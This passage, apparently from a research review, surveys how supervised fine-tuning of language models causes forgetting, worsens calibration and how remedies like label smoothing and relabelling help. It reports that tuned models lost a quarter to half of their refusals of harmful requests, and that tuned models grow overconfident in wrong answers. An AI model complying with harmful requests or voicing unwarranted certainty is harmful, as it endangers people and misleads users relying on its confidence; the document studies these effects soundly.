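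The tuned model gives the starting model's predicted token a geometric mean probability of about 45% after 100 steps and 42% after 200. The same calculation for rank 256, which trains 32 times as many parameters, gives these scores.

| Update steps | Rank 8 | Rank 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Doubling the number of steps at rank 8 adds almost as much drift as training 32 times as many parameters. But every step used new examples, so the formula can't separate the effect of more updates from the effect of more data. It also shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond 260 steps.

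The drift came with a loss of refusals, even at rank 8, where the models forget least. Kalajdzievski gave the models 50 harmful requests. The starting model refused 32, the model tuned on news refused 24, and the one tuned on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither tuned model refused anything that the starting model had accepted, so the news model had lost a quarter of the original refusals and the OpenOrca model had lost half.

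### Does early stopping avoid forgetting?

Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting rises in a nearly straight line as the loss on the tuning data falls:

- On OpenOrca, forgetting = 2.048 − 1.733 × tuning loss.
- On news, forgetting = 3.129 − 1.062 × tuning loss.

Lowering the tuning loss by 0.1 therefore increases forgetting by about 0.17 points on OpenOrca and 0.11 on news. The lines account for 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation, whatever the LoRA rank. Kalajdzievski concludes that neither early stopping nor training fewer parameters can avoid forgetting. Under the formula, stopping earlier does reduce forgetting, but by Kalajdzievski's argument it also leaves the model with a worse fit to the tuning data.

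Another test by Kalajdzievski weakens even this claim. It covered full fine-tuning, very high LoRA ranks, training only the top three layers, and IA3, a method that trains about a million parameters. Across these methods, the straight line explained only 19% of the variation in forgetting, whereas the formula with P and N explained 87%. Models tuned with IA3 or only in the top three layers forgot more than expected from how well they fit. Forgetting therefore depends on the tuning method as well as on how well the model fits.

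Early stopping protected known facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, which seems to contradict Kalajdzievski, but the two results used different measures. Suppose a model gives the right country a probability of 0.9 before tuning and 0.7 after. That token's contribution to the forgetting score rises from 0.11 to 0.36, but the country is still the most probable answer, so a factual test would show no loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw something similar inside their model, where the representations of known places moved by about 5% in the first epoch, even in the runs that lost almost no facts.

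The goals of fine-tuning also differed. Gekhman and colleagues used a development set of questions that the model had to answer from its pretrained knowledge. The score on this set peaks, almost by definition, when the model recalls that knowledge best, and fitting the unknown facts only lowers it. Early stopping is therefore a good protection when fine-tuning is meant to draw out what a model already knows. It works poorly when the goal is to teach the model something new, such as last month's news, because there is no such peak to stop at.

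### What changes in the responses

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) examined drift token by token in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They tuned several base models, mainly from the Llama 2 family, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

1. The tuned model writes a response, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the instruction and the response so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
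3. If the tuned model's token is also the base model's top choice, it counts as unshifted. If the base model ranks it second or third, it is marginal, and if lower, shifted.

With LoRA, the tuned model differed only slightly from the base model, mostly in the first 5% of each sentence. The difference typically affected words such as "However" and "typically". After that, the tuned model mostly continued the sentence as the base model would have. With full fine-tuning, the difference was much larger and ran through the whole sentence, including the content words. With both methods, the difference was smaller in larger models.

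Ghosh and colleagues conclude that after LoRA fine-tuning, the knowledge in a model's responses still comes from the base model, while full fine-tuning degrades that knowledge. They used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods. However, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. The rate Ghosh and colleagues used is at the bottom of the range that suited LoRA in those experiments, which may be partly why their LoRA models changed little.

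#### Where the wrong words come from

Ghosh and colleagues then traced errors back to the tuning data. Four experts marked false or useless phrases in the fully tuned models' responses, and about 72% of these phrases appeared word for word in the tuning set. This overlap alone isn't strong evidence that the errors came from the tuning data, since a large tuning set contains many common phrases. The experts therefore also read the examples containing these phrases and judged whether each phrase had come from an example about a similar concept.

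Of 1,000 wrong phrases from fully tuned models, 87% were judged to come from the tuning data, compared with only 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. For instance, a model asked for the longest and shortest words in English took parts of its answer from tuning examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Another model, asked what causes the northern lights, explained where to see them because its tuning set contained that instead.

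These links depend on human judgement, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to detect. A stricter test would remove the suspected example, retrain the model and check whether the error goes away. Still, the pattern fits the idea that learning one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things. It also suggests that some of the damage from fine-tuning occurs when a similar but wrong answer replaces a correct one.

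### How much does LoRA protect?

Biderman and colleagues measured both learning and forgetting in Llama 2 7B. They tuned it on programming and on mathematics, searching separately for the best learning rate for each method. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense, pronouns and school science, where guessing would average about 33%.

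On about 110,000 programming examples, full fine-tuning reached 49.7% on HumanEval. LoRA learned less at commonly used ranks, reaching 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four epochs. It also forgot less, scoring 50.9% on the three older tests at rank 64, compared with 41.4% for full fine-tuning.

In programming, LoRA at rank 256 scored 49.8% on HumanEval, matching full fine-tuning, and still forgot less. Its advantage therefore didn't come simply from learning less, which stopping full fine-tuning early would also achieve. In mathematics the advantage mostly disappeared. After 16 epochs on mathematical instruction data, LoRA at rank 256 scored 56.7% on the older tests and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%, and Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The programming result goes against Kalajdzievski's claim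 that how well a model fits the fine-tuning data determines how much it forgets, while the mathematical result is roughly in line with it.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports another case in which LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the tuning task equally well. It also found that LoRA can forget more if the learning rate is too high. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still caused a substantial loss of accuracy in the model's original domain.

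The amount of training data was a poor predictor of forgetting across these runs. Biderman and colleagues also continued pretraining the model on 20 billion tokens of Python code. After full training on all of it, the model scored 54.5% on the older tests. The programming instruction data lowered the score to 41.4%, though it amounted to at most 1.2 billion tokens even with 16 passes. It may have done more harm with far fewer tokens because it consisted entirely of one kind of task and the model saw it repeatedly.

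### Ordinary tuning, and narrow or sequential tuning

Biderman and colleagues tuned the same model on Tülu v2, a general-purpose instruction set that mixes many tasks. With both methods, the tuned model did better than the base model in conversation, in mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

Harmon and colleagues looked for losses alongside such gains in models that companies have released. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table uses their correction for lucky guesses, so "known" means the estimated share of questions that the model could answer without guessing.

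| Model | Known before → after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 50.2% → 52.7% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 58.6% → 62.1% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.7% → 71.3% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.3% → 74.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54.5% → 55.1% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Every model answered slightly more questions correctly after fine-tuning, but each also forgot the answers to 7% to 11% of all questions. For the smallest Qwen model, that is about a sixth of the questions it could answer before. The gains were largest in mathematics, at 16 to 19 points.

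Several features of the comparison blur these figures:

- Companies usually follow SFT with training on human preferences or with reinforcement learning, and a released model combines the effects of all of them.
- The base models answered after seeing solved examples, while the tuned ones received only an instruction and reasoned step by step.
- The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so some answers would change between two runs of the same model. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues think barely changed from its starting model, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. This gives a rough idea of the noise for a strong model.

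Harmon and colleagues report the sharpest losses in groups they call "culture" and "knowledge", with Llama 3.1 losing 25.3 points in culture. Those names are misleading, because the culture group consists of two tasks, judging sentences about sports and recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and understanding short stories. Liberal arts and science come closest to textbook knowledge, and the Qwen models lost 4 to 9 points in liberal arts and gained 5 to 12 in science.

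#### Larger losses

Harmon and colleagues also tested models that outside groups had tuned further with SFT on worked solutions to problems. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on mathematics, lost 28.8 of its starting model's 54.5 points. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on programming lost 17.7 of 62.4. OpenThinker3, also a 7-billion-parameter model, was tuned on a broader mixture and lost 8.4 points but gained 9.7. Models tuned on small sets of solutions lost between 2.6 and 7.7 points, depending mainly on model size.

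The largest losses in the literature come from tuning on one task after another. In Luo and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, as cited by Kalajdzievski, accuracy on the social-science part of MMLU fell from 36.18% to 26.06%. Guessing scores 25%, so after correcting for luck, the share of questions the model knew fell from about 15% to 1%.

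None of the instruction-tuned models in the table above forgot anything by Luo and colleagues' measure, the change in the overall score. Luo and colleagues found that forgetting increased with model size between 1 and 7 billion parameters, whereas Harmon and colleagues found that it generally decreased between 3 and 32 billion.

The training probably explains most of the difference. When a model is tuned on one task after another, nothing in the current dataset rewards it for keeping the skills that earlier tasks needed, while a broad mixture trains many skills at once. Selection also plays a part, because companies test their models on benchmarks like these and are unlikely to release one whose performance has collapsed. Large general losses therefore seem to come from narrow or sequential tuning and are not typical of ordinary SFT.

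That conclusion covers multiple-choice tests, where the correct answer is among the options. It doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on ordinary human-written responses made a model's biographies less accurate, since a model can pick the correct fact from a list and still fail to produce it in a paragraph.

### Erased, or harder to reach?

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue that fine-tuning skews the model's guess about which task a prompt calls for, rather than erasing its abilities. One way to write this idea is

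P(right answer) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(right answer | task),

where the sum runs over the tasks that the model might take the prompt to mean. Suppose that, before tuning, a model treats a question as something to answer 90% of the time and as the start of a computer program 10% of the time. When it answers, it is right 80% of the time, and when it writes a program it never gives the answer. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If tuning on code reverses the proportions, accuracy falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed at all.

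Harmon and colleagues saw cases of this. When asked a question such as who was president of the United States, a model with further pretraining on code could reply with an answer followed by code, which made the answer hard to extract. Showing the model solved examples first, to make the task clear, removed much of the apparent forgetting. Models that outside groups had tuned on programming solutions sometimes put their answers inside Python code, or answered with a number from the options when the test required a letter. Some of the 17.7-point loss they reported is therefore probably due to answers in the wrong format.

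This explanation works less well for the facts that models lost in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues. Their tuning and test questions had the same simple form, so the model was unlikely to mistake the task. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the losses depended on which place names the model had learned. But a fact can become hard to retrieve even when the model interprets the question correctly.

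Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, proposed a way to tell whether a model lacks a fact or has it but can't retrieve it. They ran two kinds of test on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

- **Encoding.** The model receives the passage that leads up to the fact and has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks.
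- **Knowledge.** The model receives four questions without the passage, two asking for one half of the fact and two for the other. For instance, one question might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and its reverse might ask where Oasis played its first gig. A fact counts as known only if the model succeeds more than half the time on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. The strongest models had encoded little-known facts nearly as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25 points. Models also struggled with reversed questions that they could answer correctly when given the answer options.

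The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions, because passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. The passage of about 100 words may also help a model guess a fact it never stored. Still, these effects would have to be large to explain a gap of 25 points or more, and the recovery through reasoning is good evidence that many of the missing answers were in the model.

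Calderon and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning made the facts harder to reach. Their method could test this in experiments like those of Gekhman and colleagues, where training to convergence on unknown facts made the model fail on many of the facts it had known best. If the model could still complete those facts when given the original passage, the training had mostly damaged access to them. If it couldn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because no finite set of prompts can prove that a fact has been erased.

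## What does fine-tuning do to a model's calibration?

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning. Before, it was unsure about most of its 30 errors, but afterwards it is sure about all of them. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but its calibration has got worse, so users can no longer use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of correct answers equals that confidence. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for instance, 70% should be right. Researchers usually measure how far a model falls short of this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort its answers into groups by confidence, typically ten groups of equal width, and calculate

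ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in group m, acc_m is the share of those that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence.

Take 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 90% and 40 with a confidence of 60%. If 42 of the 60 are right, their accuracy is 70%, a gap of 0.20. If 24 of the 40 are right, their accuracy is 60% and there is no gap. Then

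ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. A low ECE also doesn't make confidence useful. The model in the example gets 66 answers right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 66%, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell which answers were wrong.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

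Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways.

- **Token probabilities.** On a multiple-choice test, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D. For a written answer, they combine the probabilities of its tokens.
- **Repeated sampling.** They ask the same question many times and measure how well the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers are "Ernest Holmes", the confidence is 70%.
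- **The model's own words.** They ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

The three measures can differ for the same answer. A model could give a place name a probability of 0.3, produce it in 6 of 20 attempts, and still write that it is 95% sure. So a change in one measure during fine-tuning doesn't imply the same change in the others.

### Released models are much more overconfident than their base models

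*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the answer letters as the measure of confidence. It tests each tuned model with and without its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

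| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Using the chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so most of the loss in calibration comes from the change in weights. In each family, the smaller model ended up less well calibrated than the larger one. With the template, the smallest Gemma model was right 58% of the time, and its ECE of 0.42 is about what it would get by being certain of every answer.

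The tuned models were still poorly calibrated when asked directly for their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model all four options in turn and asked how likely each was to be correct. Three of the four are always wrong, so a model that answered "100%" every time would have an ECE of 0.75. When the models answered in percentages, ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with the template.

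Part of the excess confidence comes from a bias towards the model's own answers. The models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average without retraining, but by only about 0.02 for the larger Llama model when it put its confidence into words.

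The calibration gap between base and tuned models is wider on harder tests. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested seven pairs of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The base models had an ECE between 0.02 and 0.07 and the tuned versions between 0.33 and 0.66, on average a rise of more than tenfold. Accuracy rose or fell by at most 3 points. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. The gap is larger partly because a model that is certain of everything has an ECE equal to its error rate, so a harder test leaves more room for overconfidence.

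Hu and colleagues also found that blending the weights of the base and tuned models can recover much of the lost calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a blend 70% of the way from base to tuned had an ECE of 0.065 and answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 0.320 and 29.1% for the tuned model.

Like the released models that Harmon and colleagues compared, these tuned models combine the effects of SFT with those of later training stages. Hu and colleagues say they use "instruction tuning" to mean all of these stages. The later stages could plausibly add overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research in which the reward models used in reinforcement learning gave confident responses higher scores, whether or not they were right.

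### Supervised fine-tuning on its own

To see what SFT does without those later stages, researchers have to run the training themselves. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on each of two instruction datasets, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture. They measured ECE on GlobalMMLU, a set of MMLU questions in 42 languages.

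| Base model | ECE before tuning | After OpenHermes | After Tulu3Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

SFT alone is therefore enough to harm calibration, though for the two larger models the harm is much smaller than in most of the released pairs. The models gained between 1 and 5 points of accuracy, but their confidence rose by more. In Yoruba, which does not appear in the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. The models had apparently become more confident in general, even where they had learned nothing new.

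In the same experiments, Mistral was an exception on MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual test. Its ECE fell slightly after tuning, from 0.150 to about 0.13, while Llama's rose from 0.143 to about 0.16.

#### Steps, variety and method

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied which features of training affect calibration. They tuned LLaMA 7B for three epochs and measured ECE after each epoch on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. Calibration got worse with further training in almost every experiment.

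Zhu and colleagues also compared two datasets cut to the same size. Alpaca, whose responses came from an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than the human-written Open Assistant data. After one epoch on Open Assistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration then worsened. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to Alpaca's responses being less varied. OpenAI's model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from only 175 seed tasks, and when the responses are mapped by meaning, Alpaca's form dense clusters while Open Assistant's are spread more evenly. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so variety is only one possible explanation.

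Models fine-tuned with LoRA were better calibrated on all three tasks than fully fine-tuned models. Each further epoch often raised ECE by only about 0.001 with LoRA, while calibration visibly worsened with full fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the Alpaca model further with reinforcement learning, and its ECE didn't get significantly worse. This suggests that SFT can cause most of the harm to calibration, but the evidence comes from one small model that was already overconfident when the reinforcement learning began.

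### Why would fine-tuning inflate confidence?

On examples that a model has not seen before, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often it is right, so overconfidence does not always lower the loss. Suppose its preferred answer to new two-choice questions is right 70% of the time. If it gives that answer a probability of 0.7, its average loss is about 0.61. If it gives 0.9, the average rises to about 0.76, because the loss is much higher in the 30% of cases where it is wrong.

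This changes once the model has memorised an example, because it then always gets that example right. Raising the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, and the extra confidence is never penalised. Each further pass over a small dataset therefore pushes the model to be more confident, and some of that confidence carries over to questions it has not memorised. Pretraining mostly uses text that is new to the model, which may be why Zhu and colleagues found that longer pretraining improved calibration while longer fine-tuning harmed it. Pretraining does not always prevent overconfidence, though, since the model that Zucchet and colleagues pretrained on invented biographies became overconfident about people it had never seen.

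SFT may also make a model overconfident by teaching it to sound sure without grounds, but this conjecture concerns facts that the model lacks. Memorisation would inflate confidence even if the model already knew every fact in the tuning set.

#### The diversity of internal features

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, offer an explanation based on what happens inside the network. Before a model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called features. A theorem from earlier research limits how badly calibrated a model can be on data unlike its training data:

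error on new data ≤ error on training data + d / σ_min + other terms,

where d is the number of features and σ_min measures how far they vary independently of each other. If some features nearly duplicate others, σ_min is close to zero and the limit becomes very loose.

For example, if two features have correlation r, then σ_min = 1 − r. The middle term is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 at a correlation of 0.2 and 2 / 0.05 = 40 at 0.95. Huang, Lu and Zeng cite studies in which fine-tuning made features less diverse, and conclude that this loss of diversity is why SFT harms calibration.

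The argument shows only that the error could be larger, since a looser upper limit doesn't mean the actual error has grown. The same limit also covers classification errors, so by this explanation accuracy should fall too, but it rose in the multilingual experiments. The theorem also makes strong assumptions, including that each pair of features follows a bell-shaped distribution. Loss of diversity may contribute to worse calibration, but memorisation explains more directly why confidence in particular rises.

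### Label smoothing

If certainty on memorised examples is the problem, one remedy is to stop rewarding it. Ordinary SFT sets a target of 100% for the correct token. Label smoothing takes a small share of that, β, and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary of K tokens:

loss = (1 − β) × [−log p(correct token)] + (β / K) × Σ_v [−log p(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct token has a probability of about 0.9. If the model gives it 0.99, ordinary training still pushes its score up with a force of 0.01, but smoothed training pushes it down with a force of 0.09.

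Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Each cell of the table gives ECE on MMLU without smoothing and then with β = 0.1.

| Base model | Alpaca | Tulu3Mixture | OpenHermes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
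| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in every case and changed accuracy by at most about a point. Alpaca again gave the worst calibration for Mistral and Llama, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found, although these datasets differ in many ways besides variety. In the multilingual experiments, smoothing reduced Llama's ECE after tuning from about 0.07 to between 0.03 and 0.04, close to the base model's 0.023.

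Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gained less from smoothing than the 8-billion-parameter model. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small network with a large vocabulary has trouble concentrating its probability on a single token, so smoothing has less overconfidence to correct. Too much smoothing can also reduce accuracy.

Smoothing has a more basic limit because its formula applies the same discount to every example, whether the model knows the answer well or is guessing. It can lower average confidence to the right level, which improves ECE, without making the model better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

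### Results that point the other way

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) found that tuning did not consistently harm calibration. The models sorted voice-assistant requests, such as setting an alarm, into 60 categories. Calibration was worse after tuning in five of eight pairs of base and tuned models and better in three. In the three that improved, ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B.

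Hu and colleagues also tested the two Qwen models and found that their ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.47 and from 0.06 to 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B became less well calibrated in the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. So whether tuning improves or worsens the same model's calibration can depend on the test and the measure.

Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence very differently from studies on MMLU, where researchers need only compare the probabilities of a few letters. They had the models write the category name with no solved examples to copy, and used the probability of the whole text as the confidence. They call this an approximation, since longer names get lower probabilities, and their test covers only 500 requests from one dataset. The tuned models may also have an advantage because they have learned to answer in the form the prompt asks for. This result is a good reason not to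 call the harm universal, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the multiple-choice findings.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports a more even split. It fine-tuned six models on translation, reading questions and school mathematics, and tracked 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or both. Calibration got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in the other 104.

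These figures use a different measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It shows how much the average quality of the answers improves when the least confident ones are thrown out first:

PRR = (gain from rejecting by confidence) / (gain from rejecting by true quality),

with both gains measured against rejecting answers at random. A PRR of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Only the order matters, so if a model's confidence in every answer doubled, from 45% to 90% for instance, its PRR wouldn't change at all, however much its ECE grew. Uniform overconfidence, the kind that released models show on multiple-choice tests, is invisible to this measure.

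The even split also comes partly from how the results are counted. Some of the 12 scores rise when the model is more confident, while others, such as the entropy of its token probabilities, rise when it is less confident. The paper doesn't reverse the second group, so the same change counts as an improvement for one score and a decline for its opposite. On translation with BART, a small model, PRR rose by 0.209 for average token probability and fell by 0.208 for average token entropy. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and got worse in five, four of them in mathematics.

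Token probabilities tended to rise with each epoch whether or not the answers improved, a finding that doesn't depend on this counting. For Llama 3.1 8B on the reading questions, 53% of answers gained confidence from one epoch to the next, but only 8% gained both confidence and quality. The paper also reports that scores based on agreement between answers tend towards underconfidence. This is less certain, because the score it examined rises as the answers disagree more, so a fall could mean that the model had become more consistent.

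### More examples, or only more steps?

The evidence that more SFT worsens calibration comes from adding training steps, not distinct examples. Zhu and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and added epochs. Huang, Lu and Zeng compared datasets from different sources, so any effect of size can't be separated from the effects of content and style. No experiment described here measures ECE while varying only the number of distinct examples.

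*Confident in a Confidence Score* comes closest to testing the effect of dataset size, with tuning sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. When the number of epochs was fixed, so that larger sets also meant more training steps, calibration differed significantly between sizes in 31 of the 216 combinations. When training was fixed at 2,500 steps, it differed significantly in 13. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of size came from the extra steps, but the counts don't show whether larger sets did better or worse, and they are based on a measure of ranking.

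Even when the number of training steps is fixed, the size of the tuning set changes how often a model sees each example. In 2,500 steps, it sees each example in a set of 100 twenty times as often as it would in a set of 2,000. If repetition causes overconfidence, the larger set should give better calibration. Zhu and colleagues also expect larger and more varied instruction data to improve calibration, but they did not test this. Practical tuning sets can also be far larger than 2,000 examples, and the results at that scale could differ.

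The effect of unfamiliar facts on ECE is just as uncertain, because these studies didn't sort their tuning examples by what the base model knew. In the MMLU experiment by Kang and colleagues, a tuned model's predictions on unfamiliar questions moved towards 25% for each of the four letters. Those predictions are uninformed but well calibrated, since a blind guess among four letters is right about a quarter of the time. Fitting unfamiliar examples therefore need not make a model overconfident when there are few possible answers and the model has seen them equally often. An open question such as "Where is Benedict located?" has no such short list of answers to guess from.

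## Can training be changed so that the extra data does less harm?

Rewriting or filtering responses keeps unfamiliar claims out of the training data, but someone has to find those claims first, and the model never learns them. Other remedies keep every example and change the labels or the training procedure. Some of these still stop the model from learning the unfamiliar facts, while others let it learn them and try to protect what it already knows. Few of these remedies address the model's habit of guessing.

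### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, since it needs only a development set and a test after every epoch. It works because the model has hardly started to learn the unknown facts by the best epoch, so it doesn't help developers who want the model to learn those facts.

The main weakness of early stopping, as Gekhman and colleagues noted, is that the tasks in a mixed dataset may have different best stopping points. Kaplan and colleagues ran into this when they tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Accuracy on facts the model knew peaked at 86.9% after the third epoch and fell to 80.3% after the fourth. Response quality, however, was best after the fourth epoch, so a developer who stopped there would have got the best responses but also most of the loss in factual accuracy.

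### Relabelling unknown examples as "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions but replacing their answers with "I don't know". They used SliCK to sort the examples into known and unknown, and otherwise trained as usual. Their tuning set was half known and half unknown. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Labels and stopping point | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
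| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, early stopping | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Relabelled, early stopping | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Original, convergence | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Relabelled, convergence | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The 61.8% covers only the questions that the relabelled model answered, so it can't be compared directly with the 43.0%. Out of all questions, the relabelled model got 0.587 × 61.8 ≈ 36% right, about 7 points fewer than the model with the original labels, but it gave far fewer wrong answers.

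Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. The two models score the same at early stopping when

43.0 − 57.0c = 36.3 − 22.4c, which gives c ≈ 0.19.

Relabelling is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

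Although the 61.8% held steady, the relabelled model refused more questions at convergence than at early stopping, and its share of right answers fell by about 2 points. With the original labels, that share fell by 4 points, so relabelling reduced the damage from long training but didn't remove it.

Training a model to admit ignorance on unfamiliar questions targets its habit of guessing. It also takes the new facts out of the data, which leaves little to interfere with the old ones. But the refusals have to be attached to the right questions, as Kang and colleagues showed by scattering refusals at random. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 test answers per example to label which questions were unfamiliar, and the labels hold only for the base model they tested.

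### Training only the attention layers

Kaplan and colleagues looked for a way to keep a model from learning new facts without sorting the examples into known and unknown. They repeated their main experiment on the small Qwen model but updated only the attention layers. The model learned the question format and got 94.6% of the known tuning questions right, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts. Its accuracy on held-out facts was 93.1%, compared with 78.0% with ordinary SFT, which updates everything, and 78.2% when they updated only the feed-forward layers.

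This fits the view that feed-forward layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. But further tests suggest that the harm depends on how many new facts the model learns, whichever layers it uses to learn them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24% of the new facts and scored 88.3% on the held-out ones. When they trained a different part, it learned 9% and scored 91.8%.

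It isn't clear whether the method works in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write of their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that training the whole attention block doesn't prevent forgetting, and that only training one of its four matrices alone does. But their detailed figures, which match the small model's, show the whole block working at least as well as any single matrix. Anyone who uses this method on a larger model should test it first.

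### Self-distillation

Freezing layers does not help a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher for the later one.

1. Train the model for one epoch on known examples only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model. This is the teacher.
3. Continue training on the known and unknown examples together, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions.

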